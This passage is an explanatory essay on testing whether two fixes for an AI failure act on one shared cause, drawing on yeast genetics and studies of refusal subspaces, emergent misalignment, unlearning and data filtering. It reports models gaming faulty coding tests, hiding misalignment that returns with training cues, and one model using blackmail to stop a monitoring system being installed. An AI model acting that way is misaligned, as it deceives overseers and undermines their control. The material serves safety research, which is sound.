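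Profiles have also led to predictions that experiments confirmed. The profile of *IPA1*, an essential gene that had been little studied, resembled those of genes that finish the ends of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. Costanzo and colleagues tested a strain with a damaged *IPA1* and found widespread errors in that process. Bellay and colleagues used blocks of interactions to predict that *VIP1* and *IPK1* help to copy and repair DNA, then showed that yeast without either gene grew poorly when exposed to a DNA-damaging chemical.

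Smaller data sets give weaker results. *Derivation of genetic interaction networks from quantitative phenotype data* tested 19 mutants with a panel of 119 deletions and compared 7,192 pairs of profiles. Only 23 pairs were significantly informative about each other, at a threshold that about seven would pass by chance, although the strongest matches tended to involve mutations with similar effects. A developer with five or ten fixes would have far less data.

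Similar profiles can have a trivial cause. Deleting one gene sometimes damages its neighbour on the chromosome, which gives the two genes similar profiles whatever their functions. Usaj, Tan and colleagues (2017) estimated in *TheCellMap.org* that this could affect fewer than 7% of the genes tested. Two safety fixes might likewise have similar profiles only because both sets of training examples happened to shorten the model's answers.

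Dissimilar profiles do not rule out a connection either. The proteins made by the yeast genes *RTT109* and *VPS75* form a known complex, but the genes' profiles have a correlation of −0.1, and a method that grouped genes by profile alone missed them. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues found the pair by adding evidence of which proteins bind to each other. Across three benchmarks, their method was over 50% more accurate than earlier approaches at identifying related proteins. It was also at least 50% more accurate than a simpler method that used both kinds of evidence, so some of the gain came from using known complexes to learn how to weigh each kind. AI developers have no comparable list of known defects to learn from, but they can look inside the model for direct evidence of what each fix changes.

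## Checking for a shared cause inside the model

Failure rates, shared cures and interaction profiles can show that fixes A and B act on the same causal chain, but not whether they act on the same link. To find that out, a developer has to measure the link itself, which is easier in a language model than in a yeast cell because the developer can read and overwrite any number inside the model.

### The restoration test

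Suppose the developer suspects that the invented model fails because it prefers agreeing to being accurate. On a separate set of prompts, the developer finds a pattern of activations that is strong when the model gives in to a user and weak when it doesn't. This pattern is the candidate defect. The test has four steps:

1. **Change the candidate in the unmodified model.** Weakening the pattern should lower the 40% failure rate, and strengthening it should raise the rate. A random pattern of the same size should do neither.
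2. **Measure the candidate under each fix.** Both A and B should weaken it.
3. **Restore the candidate under each fix.** For every test prompt, the developer copies the pattern's strength from the unmodified model into the model with A, and then into the model with B. The failures should return in both.
4. **Repeat the restoration with fix C**, which teaches the model facts. Restoring the pattern should not undo C's gain.

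The third step distinguishes one shared defect from two defects that are both necessary for the failure. Failure rates of 40%, 20%, 24% and 20% fit either explanation. If there are two defects, fix A removes the model's preference for agreeing, and fix B stops the model from picking up the user's belief.

| Arrangement | A | A, pattern restored | B | B, pattern restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared defect | 20% | 40% | 24% | 40% |
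| Two defects, both necessary | 20% | 40% | 24% | 24% |

In the second row, B never weakened the pattern, so there is nothing to restore.

Statisticians call a variable that carries part of a cause's effect a *mediator*, and the part it carries the *indirect effect*. Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in a study of gender bias, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats every component of a model as a possible mediator.

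Real results will probably be less clean than those in the table. For example, restoring the pattern under A might raise the failure rate from 20% to 38%, while weakening it in the unmodified model to its level under A might lower the rate from 40% to 25%.

| | Pattern at its original strength | Pattern as weak as under A |
|---|---|---|
| Without fix A | 40% | 25% |
| With fix A | 38% | 20% |

Restoring the pattern suggests that it accounts for 18 of Fix A's 20 points, while weakening it directly suggests 15. The difference is another interaction: 20 − 25 − 38 + 40 = −3. Of those 20 points, 15 therefore come from weakening the pattern alone, 2 come from A's other changes alone, and 3 require both.

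Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a standard way of measuring a component's importance includes this interaction. They ranked *attention heads*, the units that move information between words, by both kinds of measurement. On a grammar task where the paired prompts differed by one word, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. On a task with less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.15 in one model. A developer should therefore run the test in both directions and use prompt pairs that differ as little as possible.

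### What the test assumes

*Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) lists three assumptions behind mediation analysis. One of them, *sequential ignorability*, means that no hidden factor influences both the choice of fix and the results, or both the mediator and the failures. The regression on agreement scores was weakest on the second condition, because the developer had not set those scores. Overwriting the pattern largely solves that problem.

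*Consistency* is harder to satisfy. In this test, it means that a value the developer writes into the model has the same effect as it would if it arose naturally. Retraining may change how later layers use the pattern, so a strength copied from the unmodified model might have a different effect in the retrained one. The pattern may also represent both a preference for agreeing and something else, such as a polite tone, in which case the developer would restore both.

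*Positivity* requires every relevant value of the mediator to be possible with and without the fix. If the model with A never produces the original pattern, restoring that pattern puts the model in a state users will never encounter. Checking that the answers remain coherent helps, but doesn't prove the model is working normally.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the developer may have chosen a mediator that reveals little about the defect. Every effective fix changes the model's final answer, so a mediator close to that answer will pass the first three steps for almost any pair of fixes.

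### Overlap and the final decision

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem by studying refusal and sycophancy in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It divided each behavior into categories. One set of refusal prompts had five categories: harmful requests, copyright, sexual content, deception, and other policy violations.

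For each request, they told the model once to comply and once to refuse, and recorded the difference in its activations at the last token. They then found the two directions along which these differences varied most. Those directions define a plane, or two-dimensional *subspace*, for each category. The overlap between two subspaces is

overlap = (cos² *θ*₁ + cos² *θ*₂) / 2

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the *principal angles* between them. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other, and the second is the smallest angle between the directions perpendicular to that first pair. Overlap is 1 if the planes coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

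Suppose two categories share only one direction, which pushes the model towards refusing. One angle is then 0° and the other 90°, so the overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. This shows only that both categories end in the same decision, although an overlap of 0.5 looks like a substantial shared mechanism.

Sharma and colleagues therefore found the two directions most closely correlated with the model's preference for the word "REFUSE" over "COMPLY", and subtracted them before comparing categories. In Llama-3-8B, this lowered the average overlap from 0.83 to 0.67. They describe overlap before the subtraction as high in general, but their averages support that only for Llama. Average overlap rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.25 to 0.27, and in Mistral-7B, from 0.30 to 0.33. All these values are far above the roughly 0.0005 expected for random planes.

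The next experiment removed one category's subspace and measured how much the preference for refusing changed in every category. The figures below are average sizes of that change, in natural-log units.

| Model | Same category | Other categories | Correlation between overlap and effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.21 |

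Removing a random plane changed the preference by 0.025 at most, so the learned subspaces do affect it. But they are barely specific to their categories. One likely reason is that Sharma and colleagues removed the original subspaces without first subtracting the decision directions from them, so each removal could also damage the decision.

Overlap gave some indication of which categories could affect each other, but it poorly predicted how strongly. Even the correlation of 0.43 means overlap accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. Among the larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B had a different pattern.

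The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspace for deception greatly changed the model's responses to requests for sexual or harmful content, but removing the subspace for either of those categories had little effect on deception. Overlap between the subspaces cannot explain this, because it is the same in both directions. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a category has more influence when its subspace lies at a smaller angle to the decision directions. The results for the smaller Gemma and Llama models fit this explanation, but in some of the larger ones, larger angles accompanied stronger effects.

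They also split some pairs of subspaces into shared and private directions. For deception and sexual content in Llama-3-8B, removing the shared directions changed the preference for refusing by about 0.9, while removing the directions private to sexual content changed it by about 2.7. Shared directions therefore don't necessarily have the largest effect on refusal.

Two fixes can affect the output through the same route even if they address different defects. Suppose fix A weakens the invented model's preference for agreeing, and fix B makes it check the fact. Both will weaken a pattern in the late layers that represents "tell the user they are right", and restoring that pattern will bring back the failures under either fix. It will also bring them back under fix C, so the test needs its fourth step. A better candidate for a shared cause would appear in earlier layers, remain after the developer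 subtracts the decision directions, and stay unchanged under C.

### One persona behind several bad training sets

The best-known proposal for a shared internal cause concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All these training sets led to malicious answers to unrelated questions.

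To look for a common cause, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many separate features. They compared its 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, and tested the 1,000 that looked most promising. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

Wang and colleagues tested the feature with two interventions. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. They limited the strength of both changes so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. The amount by which the feature increased after training also distinguished every misaligned copy they examined from every aligned one.

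This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the failure but is not its only cause. Nine other features could also produce misalignment, with different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No misaligned copy's profile matched that of any single feature.

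Wang and colleagues also found two fixes that would suit a restoration test. After 35 training steps on secure code, a model misaligned by insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. When the 35 steps used correct health advice instead, the rate was 0.5%. If restoring the toxic persona feature brought the misalignment back in both repaired models, the two fixes would probably address the same cause.

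*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later extended the evidence to four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and changing a single feature returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) identified a possible shared cause before any training on bad advice. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and used the differences in activations to define a persona subspace. Nadaf then removed that subspace throughout training on bad advice, and separately added it to a model that had received no such training.

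In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components instead. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and ranked 368 attention heads in each copy by their contribution to misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model.

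Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to a single shared cause in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code and removed it from another version trained on bad medical advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: remove the persona subspace during bad training | 27.7% | 0.0% | Random subspace: 27.5% |
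| Nadaf: add the subspace to the untouched model | 0.0% | up to 45.4% | Random vector: none |
| Haseeb and Tahir: replace five heads, medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | Random heads: 33.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: replace five heads, finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | Random heads: 55.3% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: replace five heads, sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | Random heads: 42.6% |
| Li and colleagues: remove the insecure-code direction from the medical model | 4.5% | 15.3% | The medical model's own direction: 1.3% |

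The studies used different questions and judges, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

Nadaf's first result is hard to interpret because the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained on. The intervention may have prevented the model from learning to give that advice at all, in which case we can infer little about why such training normally causes broader misalignment. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Other mechanisms may produce the rest, or removal may be less effective at that stage.

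Haseeb and Tahir came closest to a restoration test. They copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another, and compared the result with the effect of the second model's own heads. On average, the copied outputs recovered between 59% and 119% of that effect. This suggests that the heads function similarly in all three models, which is stronger evidence than finding them in the same place. But the experiment measured the models' preferences between prepared answers to only nine prompts, all written by the medical model.

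Evidence from three kinds of advice may not extend to code. Li and colleagues found that directions from the medical and financial versions of Olmo had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. Nadaf, by contrast, found that 89% of the persona subspace for code lay within a core shared with other subjects. The two findings are compatible, because Nadaf measured what the model contained before the bad training and Li and colleagues measured differences inside models after it. A model could have one general representation of reckless speakers that different training sets use in different ways.

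### When other components compensate

*Self-repair* also complicates tests that remove a component, because other components may make up for part of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that removing one attention layer made another layer's effect larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in the later layers of several models, though it was incomplete and noisy.

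In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup components compensate for removed ones in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three attention heads handle much of this task. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one was 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

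Self-repair can make one defect look like two. Suppose component P carries the signal that makes the invented model agree with users, and component Q supplies the same signal only when P is missing. The failure rate might be 40% with both present, 37% without P, 40% without Q and 10% without either. The interaction is 10 − 37 − 40 + 40 = −27, which two separate defects could also produce if each were sufficient to cause the failure. Here both components carry the same signal, so a fix that blocked it before it reached P and Q would work alone.

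Removing more components can do less damage. In the same name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads known to perform the task with outputs from a different prompt, and the preference for the right name fell by about 4.7. When they did this to all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.7. With only the 26 heads disabled, the other heads were evidently lowering the preference for the right name.

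Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent self-repair is not a reaction to damage. Some components always oppose others, and removing a component also removes the reason for the opposition. They tested this by having four models judge pairs of statements, one true and one false, while varying the signal from the components that carried most of the verdict. A signal strength *λ* of +1 is normal, 0 is halfway between the values for the two statements, and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. Between those limits, another component's contribution to the verdict follows a straight line:

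contribution = *own* + *γλ*

Suppose *own* is 1 and *γ* is −2. The second component contributes −1 when the signal is normal, +1 at *λ* = 0 and +3 at *λ* = −1. It follows the same rule in all three cases, even though it appears to compensate for the loss of the first component. The interaction between disturbing the first component and disturbing the second is the change in this contribution, which is 2 if the experimenter sets *λ* to 0 and 4 if they set it to −1. The size of the interaction therefore depends on how the experimenter removes the first component.

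Common methods do not control that choice. Suppose a component has a value of 3 for the true statement and 2 for the false one. Setting it to zero, a standard ablation, gives *λ* = −5 for the true statement, which goes far beyond reversing the signal. For the false statement it gives *λ* = +5, which exaggerates the normal signal instead of removing it. To get comparable interactions, a developer should set each component to a stated point between its two natural values and use the same point in every cell.

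The straight-line relationship held for 68 of the 81 directions that Ahmad and colleagues tested. Of these 68, 52 opposed the main signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others reasonably well (*R*² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). They used a single true-or-false task and chose directions associated with words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion of opposing directions may be quite different for other tasks or other sets of directions.

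Gong and colleagues instead describe backups as dormant until the main heads disappear. Both accounts support measuring each component with and without the other present. Gong and colleagues proved that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method, which compares these two conditions, ranked a true backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

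Not every behaviour has a backup mechanism. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studied how four models represent whether something is alive. It removed all the connections identified as responsible, then searched for a replacement. It found no strong, compact one in any of the models, though the search could have missed one spread across many components.

Developers should also measure the candidate defect again after removing it. Nadaf edited a model's weights to erase the persona subspace, then added the persona pattern back in increasing amounts. Misbehaviour returned at the same dose that produced it in the unedited model. When the pattern was measured again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to erase.

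## What experiments combining interventions have found

Several research groups have applied more than one intervention to the same language model, usually to find out whether the interventions work well together rather than whether they address the same defect. Their results can still help answer the second question if the experiment tested the model with neither intervention, with each one alone, and with both, and measured the same failure each time.

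### Interventions with different goals

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024), Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues tested 417 combinations of three kinds of intervention. *Knowledge editing* changes a fact the model gives in its answers. *Compression* reduces the resources needed to run the model, either by setting some weights to zero (pruning) or by storing them less precisely (quantization). *Unlearning* tries to remove hazardous knowledge. The main experiments used Llama-3 8B and applied each pair of interventions in both orders.

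The study has two metrics, both based on a score between 0 and 1:

order-free error = 1 − score in the better order

order sensitivity = difference between the scores in the two orders

The printed formula for order-free error uses the worse of the two orders, but the text describes using the better one, and the tables match the text. For one pair of interventions, the tables list an error of 0 and a sensitivity of 1, which is possible only if the better order scored 1 and the worse order scored 0.

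The score for each order combines the two metrics. The next table shows the scores for edit success, which is how often an edited model gives the new answer.

| Editing method | Other intervention | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | AWQ (quantization) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ (quantization) | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| MEMIT | Wanda (pruning) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| MEMIT | RMU (unlearning) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
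| MEMIT | Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| LoRA | Gradient ascent (unlearning) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

No single order was best for every pair. Editing worked better before GPTQ but after AWQ, and unlearning generally worked better before compression. The comparison of orders is also slightly flawed, because most compressed models have to be decompressed for editing, and Kolbeinsson and colleagues compressed them again afterwards. Their "compression first" order therefore involved compressing these models both before and after the edit.

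Most of these effects did not show up in scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Changing the order in which MEMIT and Wanda were applied changed edit success by 0.24 but did not change the MMLU score.

Damage from compression can look like an overlap between fixes. Suppose fine-tuning alone makes the model give the new answer 99% of the time, and quantization alone never does, because an unedited model has not learned the new answer. With both, the model gives it 79% of the time. The failure rates are then 100% with neither, 1% with editing, 100% with quantization and 21% with both, so the interaction is

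21 − 1 − 100 + 100 = +20

All 20 points of the shortfall are damage, because quantization alone fixes none of these failures and so can't overlap with the fixes from editing. Two fixes that repair the same defect would also produce a shortfall, so a developer should check that each fix reduces the failure on its own before drawing conclusions from one.

Good results from combining interventions with different goals don't show whether two fixes for the same failure address separate causes. MEMIT and RMU, for example, barely interfere with each other, but MEMIT aims to correct facts and RMU aims to remove hazardous knowledge. Their compatibility is useful to a developer who needs both.

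### Data filtering and later safeguards

Filtering training data and adding a safeguard after training can both target the same failure. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tried to keep them from learning about biological threats. One method was to filter out documents containing suspicious terms, and the other was *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activations when it processes harmful material.

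The released models cover all nine combinations of three training sets (unfiltered and two filtered versions) and three later treatments (none, circuit breaking, and circuit breaking with adversarial training). The paper presents the combined results as charts, so calculating an exact interaction between training set and later treatment would require testing the models again. However, the pattern across different tests is more informative than a single interaction would be.

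| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions without supporting text | Protects | Protects | Similar to either alone |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied passage | Does not protect | Protects | Protects |
| Further training on biology papers | Protects | Fails much sooner | Protects, perhaps slightly better |
| Further training and a supplied passage | Does not protect | Does not protect | Does not protect |

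On the first test alone, the two safeguards look redundant, and a developer might conclude that they act on one defect. The other tests suggest that they act on different requirements. To give a dangerous answer, the model needs the relevant knowledge and must be able to use it. Filtering removes the knowledge, and circuit breaking blocks its use. Supplying the knowledge in a passage defeats filtering alone, and further training can remove the block. If this account is right, supplying the passage and training the model further should together defeat the combined safeguards, which is what happened.

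O'Brien and colleagues also tried a third intervention, mixing deliberately false documents about biological threats into the later stage of training. They found no convincing benefit beyond filtering, and the documents often increased the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. A developer would need evidence that the documents work without filtering before calling them redundant with it. The documents may simply be a poor fix, for instance because text that sounds like biology helps the model guess answers.

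*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared two additions to filtering, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The first was RMU, an unlearning method applied after training that disrupts the model's representations of the unwanted subject. The second suppressed the knowledge during training. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed.

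They then measured how many tokens of medical text an attacker would need to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

| Training | Increase in medical task loss before the attack | Tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

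RMU seems to be the better addition before the attack because it lowers medical performance more than suppression does, but this effect is much easier to undo. Whether RMU adds much to filtering therefore depends on whether a developer judges it by medical performance before the attack or by how hard the effect is to undo.

These three rows are not enough to calculate an interaction, because Glarou and Jaggi report no model trained on unfiltered data with RMU or suppression applied. An unfiltered model needs zero tokens to recover, by definition. Filtering and RMU would therefore be additive only if RMU alone gave a resistance of 0.05 million tokens. The product rule cannot make a prediction, because it would require dividing by the unfiltered model's value of zero.

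*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) allows a rough estimate of the missing cell, RMU alone. It compared RMU with document filtering in models with 1.8 billion parameters and found that an attacker needed 1.5 times fewer tokens to undo RMU. If that ratio applied to the models in the table, RMU alone would provide about 0.67 times the resistance of filtering alone, and the two together would provide 1.67 times if their gains were additive. Glarou and Jaggi measured 1.47 times. This modest shortfall depends on combining results from models of different sizes in different experiments, so it could easily disappear if someone trained the RMU-only model.

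### Fixes that leave the defect behind a trigger

A combined experiment can cover every cell and still mislead if its test misses the conditions under which the failure occurs. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this problem in models with emergent misalignment. They examined three common fixes:

- **Mixing:** diluting the bad training data with ordinary, benign data.
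- **Later training:** training the model on good answers after it has learned from the bad data.
- **Inoculation prompting:** adding an instruction during the bad training that makes the behaviour expected or acceptable, so that the model has less reason to adopt it elsewhere.

The fixes often seemed to work on standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues then added cues from the training data. For models trained on insecure code, one cue was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Another fix, related to inoculation, had users in the training prompts ask for the insecure code for teaching purposes, and the cue for that fix was a similar classroom request.

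| Fix | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing, 90% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Later training on 10,000 good examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Classroom framing | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Mixing mostly hid the failure rather than removing it. Later training left very little of the failure, although it was still about ten times as frequent with the cue as without it.

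Inoculation gave the most extreme result. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the same unusual format as those 90 examples, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Of ten models trained with an inoculation prompt, seven did so at most 1% of the time. But when the test also included the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, could bring the persona back.

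The experiments did not combine the fixes with each other, so they cannot show whether any two share a mechanism. They do show how a developer could get the wrong answer. Without any fix, GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time in the original tests and about 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding. Suppose two fixes had the following effects on such a model, where the starting rates are real and the other numbers are hypothetical.

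| Test | Neither fix | First fix | Second fix | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | +20 |
| Questions with a cue | 65% | 25% | 30% | 12% | +22 |

The standard questions can't show whether the two fixes address the same defect, because each fix alone eliminates every failure and leaves none for the other to reduce. On questions with a cue, neither fix eliminates every failure, so their combined effect can be measured. The product rule predicts 11.5% for the pair, close to the 12% in the table, so there is no sign of a shared cause.

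The same problem could affect the invented model. Suppose that 19 of its 40 failing prompts contain a cue from its training, and that fixes A and B suppress its habit of agreeing only on prompts without one. Together they correct the other 21 prompts and leave a failure rate of 19%. A developer might start looking for a second defect to explain the remaining failures, even though the original defect causes all of them.

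Dubiński and colleagues also tried to improve inoculation. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, instead of another model's, lowered misalignment from 21.6% to 11.6% when the inoculation prompt was present. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers with written reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The reasoning itself may account for only part of that drop, because training on the same answers without the reasoning already lowered the rate to 6.3%. A next experiment could test the two changes separately and together in one model, to see whether reasoning still helps a model that trains on its own answers.

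### One belief, two ways to teach it

Two fixes can convey the same message but work differently. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied the misalignment that can follow when a model learns to reward hack. They trained Llama-3.3-70B with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems that had faulty tests the model could exploit.

One fix was an inoculation prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The other was to train the model, before it saw the coding problems, on about 56,000 invented articles and other documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. If both fixes worked by making the model believe that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, both should have prevented the wider misalignment.

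Models trained with the prompt generally scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to reward hack. The documents changed what the model said about reward hacking, and the model kept its new view under hostile questioning. But after learning to reward hack, models that had seen the documents were more misaligned than models that had not. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

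The stated belief is therefore a poor candidate for the mechanism behind inoculation. In the terms of the restoration test, the researchers changed the candidate and the failure did not decrease. The prompt may change something that the belief questions do not measure, or its presence while the model is being rewarded may matter. Its success may also depend on its absence during testing, and Dubiński and colleagues' results give good reason to repeat the misalignment tests with the inoculation prompt included.

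An appendix gives enough scores to calculate an interaction between the documents and the reward-hacking training. A higher score means more misalignment.

| | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| With documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

Reward-hacking training raised the score by 0.033 without the documents and by 0.134 with them. On two scales, the interaction is:

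difference between differences: 0.432 − 0.298 − 0.298 + 0.265 = +0.101

ratio of ratios: (0.432 / 0.298) / (0.298 / 0.265) = 1.29

A successful fix would have made the first number negative and the second less than 1. Instead, the documents and the training reinforced each other on both scales. The two cells without reinforcement learning contain one model each, so the estimates are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. The paper's permutation test (*p* = 0.016 on this score) compares reward hackers with and without the documents, so it doesn't test the interaction.

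These scores also exclude one evaluation, in which a model can use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed. The documents alone raised misbehaviour there from nearly 0 to about 0.9, so reward hacking could not raise it much further. Including that evaluation would have let this ceiling distort the measured interaction between the documents and reward hacking. Jose and Stastny excluded it for a related reason, to separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the later training.

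In another experiment, about 19,000 documents linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that the consequences of an act determine whether it is right. Neither these documents nor reward-hacking training substantially changed the model's moral reasoning on its own, but together they made it markedly more consequentialist. The experiment's design offers a plausible explanation for this super-additive result, because the documents taught the model the link and the training taught it to reward hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one, such as the association between reward hacking and bad character. They tested only one model and one training environment, so the explanation remains tentative.

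### An interaction on one outcome but not another

An experiment that tests every combination of interventions can still give weak evidence. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a command-line tool that always failed. After repeated attempts, the model received a message. The experiment varied whether the message gave technical information or reassurance and permission to stop, and whether it used impersonal language or the first person.

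| Message | Average attempts | Tasks abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, impersonal | 33.4 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 32.7 | 12% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 31.0 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person | 26.7 | 36% |

The interaction was −3.5 attempts and +18 percentage points of abandonment, so the combination had a larger effect on both outcomes than the sum of the two features' separate effects. The interaction was statistically significant for attempts (*p* = 0.046) but not for abandonment (*p* = 0.107). Santana and Vico conclude that the effect requires both features.

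That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The *p*-value of 0.046 is not corrected for testing the interaction on two outcomes, and a simple correction would require a value below 0.025. The two outcomes also overlap, because a model that gives up makes fewer attempts. With 50 tasks per message, additive effects would predict 9 abandoned tasks for the combination, and there were 18, so the whole interaction is a difference of nine tasks. If the four groups of tasks are treated as independent, the interaction's standard error is about 10 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to +38.

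The wording is also a problem. The first-person message reads "You can stop if you want", while the impersonal version reads "the option to stop is available". Santana and Vico acknowledge that the first gives permission more directly. The model may have responded to that directness, in which case the experiment did not vary the two features it was designed to vary. A larger experiment with the same wording would give a more precise estimate but would not solve this problem, so better wording and more tasks are both necessary.

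### Sparse autoencoders and a known common cause

In all these experiments, researchers are partly guessing at the cause of the failure. With sparse autoencoders, however, they know one cause of failure exactly, because it follows from the training formula.

A sparse autoencoder has to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of its features. The original kind usually keeps that number small with an *L1 penalty*, which charges for the total strength of all active features. The penalty has a side effect. Suppose one feature should have strength *x*, the autoencoder gives it strength *f*, and the penalty has weight *λ*. Training then minimizes

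(*x* − *f*)² + *λf*

The minimum is at *f* = *x* − *λ*/2. If the right strength is 5 and *λ* is 2, the autoencoder assigns the feature a strength of 4. The penalty causes this underestimate, called *shrinkage*, even when the autoencoder has found the right feature.

Three well-known variants, all from 2024 in their current form for language models, avoid this by removing the pressure that shrinks feature strengths. Google DeepMind's *gated* autoencoder separates the decision about whether a feature is active from the estimate of its strength, and applies the penalty only to the decision. *JumpReLU*, also from Google DeepMind, sets a threshold for each feature and penalizes the number of active features instead of their strength. OpenAI's version of *TopK* keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and needs no L1 penalty.

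This lets us work out what a common cause should look like in the data. Suppose shrinkage adds 1 unit to an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and missing features add 3. Two simple repairs for shrinkage are rescaling the strengths after training and using TopK.

| | Reconstruction error | Factor needed to correct the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 1.25 |
| Standard, rescaled | 3 | 1 |
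| TopK | 3 | 1 |
| TopK, rescaled | 3 | 1 |

The interaction is 3 − 3 − 3 + 4 = +1, which equals the whole gain from either repair. The last column measures the defect directly, and both repairs bring it to the same healthy value. As a further test, a developer can add the L1 penalty back to the strengths in a TopK autoencoder. The same formula then applies to the active features, so the strength should fall from 5 to 4 again.

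Real variants are harder to combine because they are mostly rival designs for the same part of the autoencoder, and some are nearly the same design. For example, the two halves of the usual gated design share their weights, and the result has the same mathematical form as JumpReLU. Comparisons such as SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark, score the variants separately, so they don't show how two variants perform together. Similar scores would be weak evidence of a common cause, since two variants could also reach the same score by finding better features.

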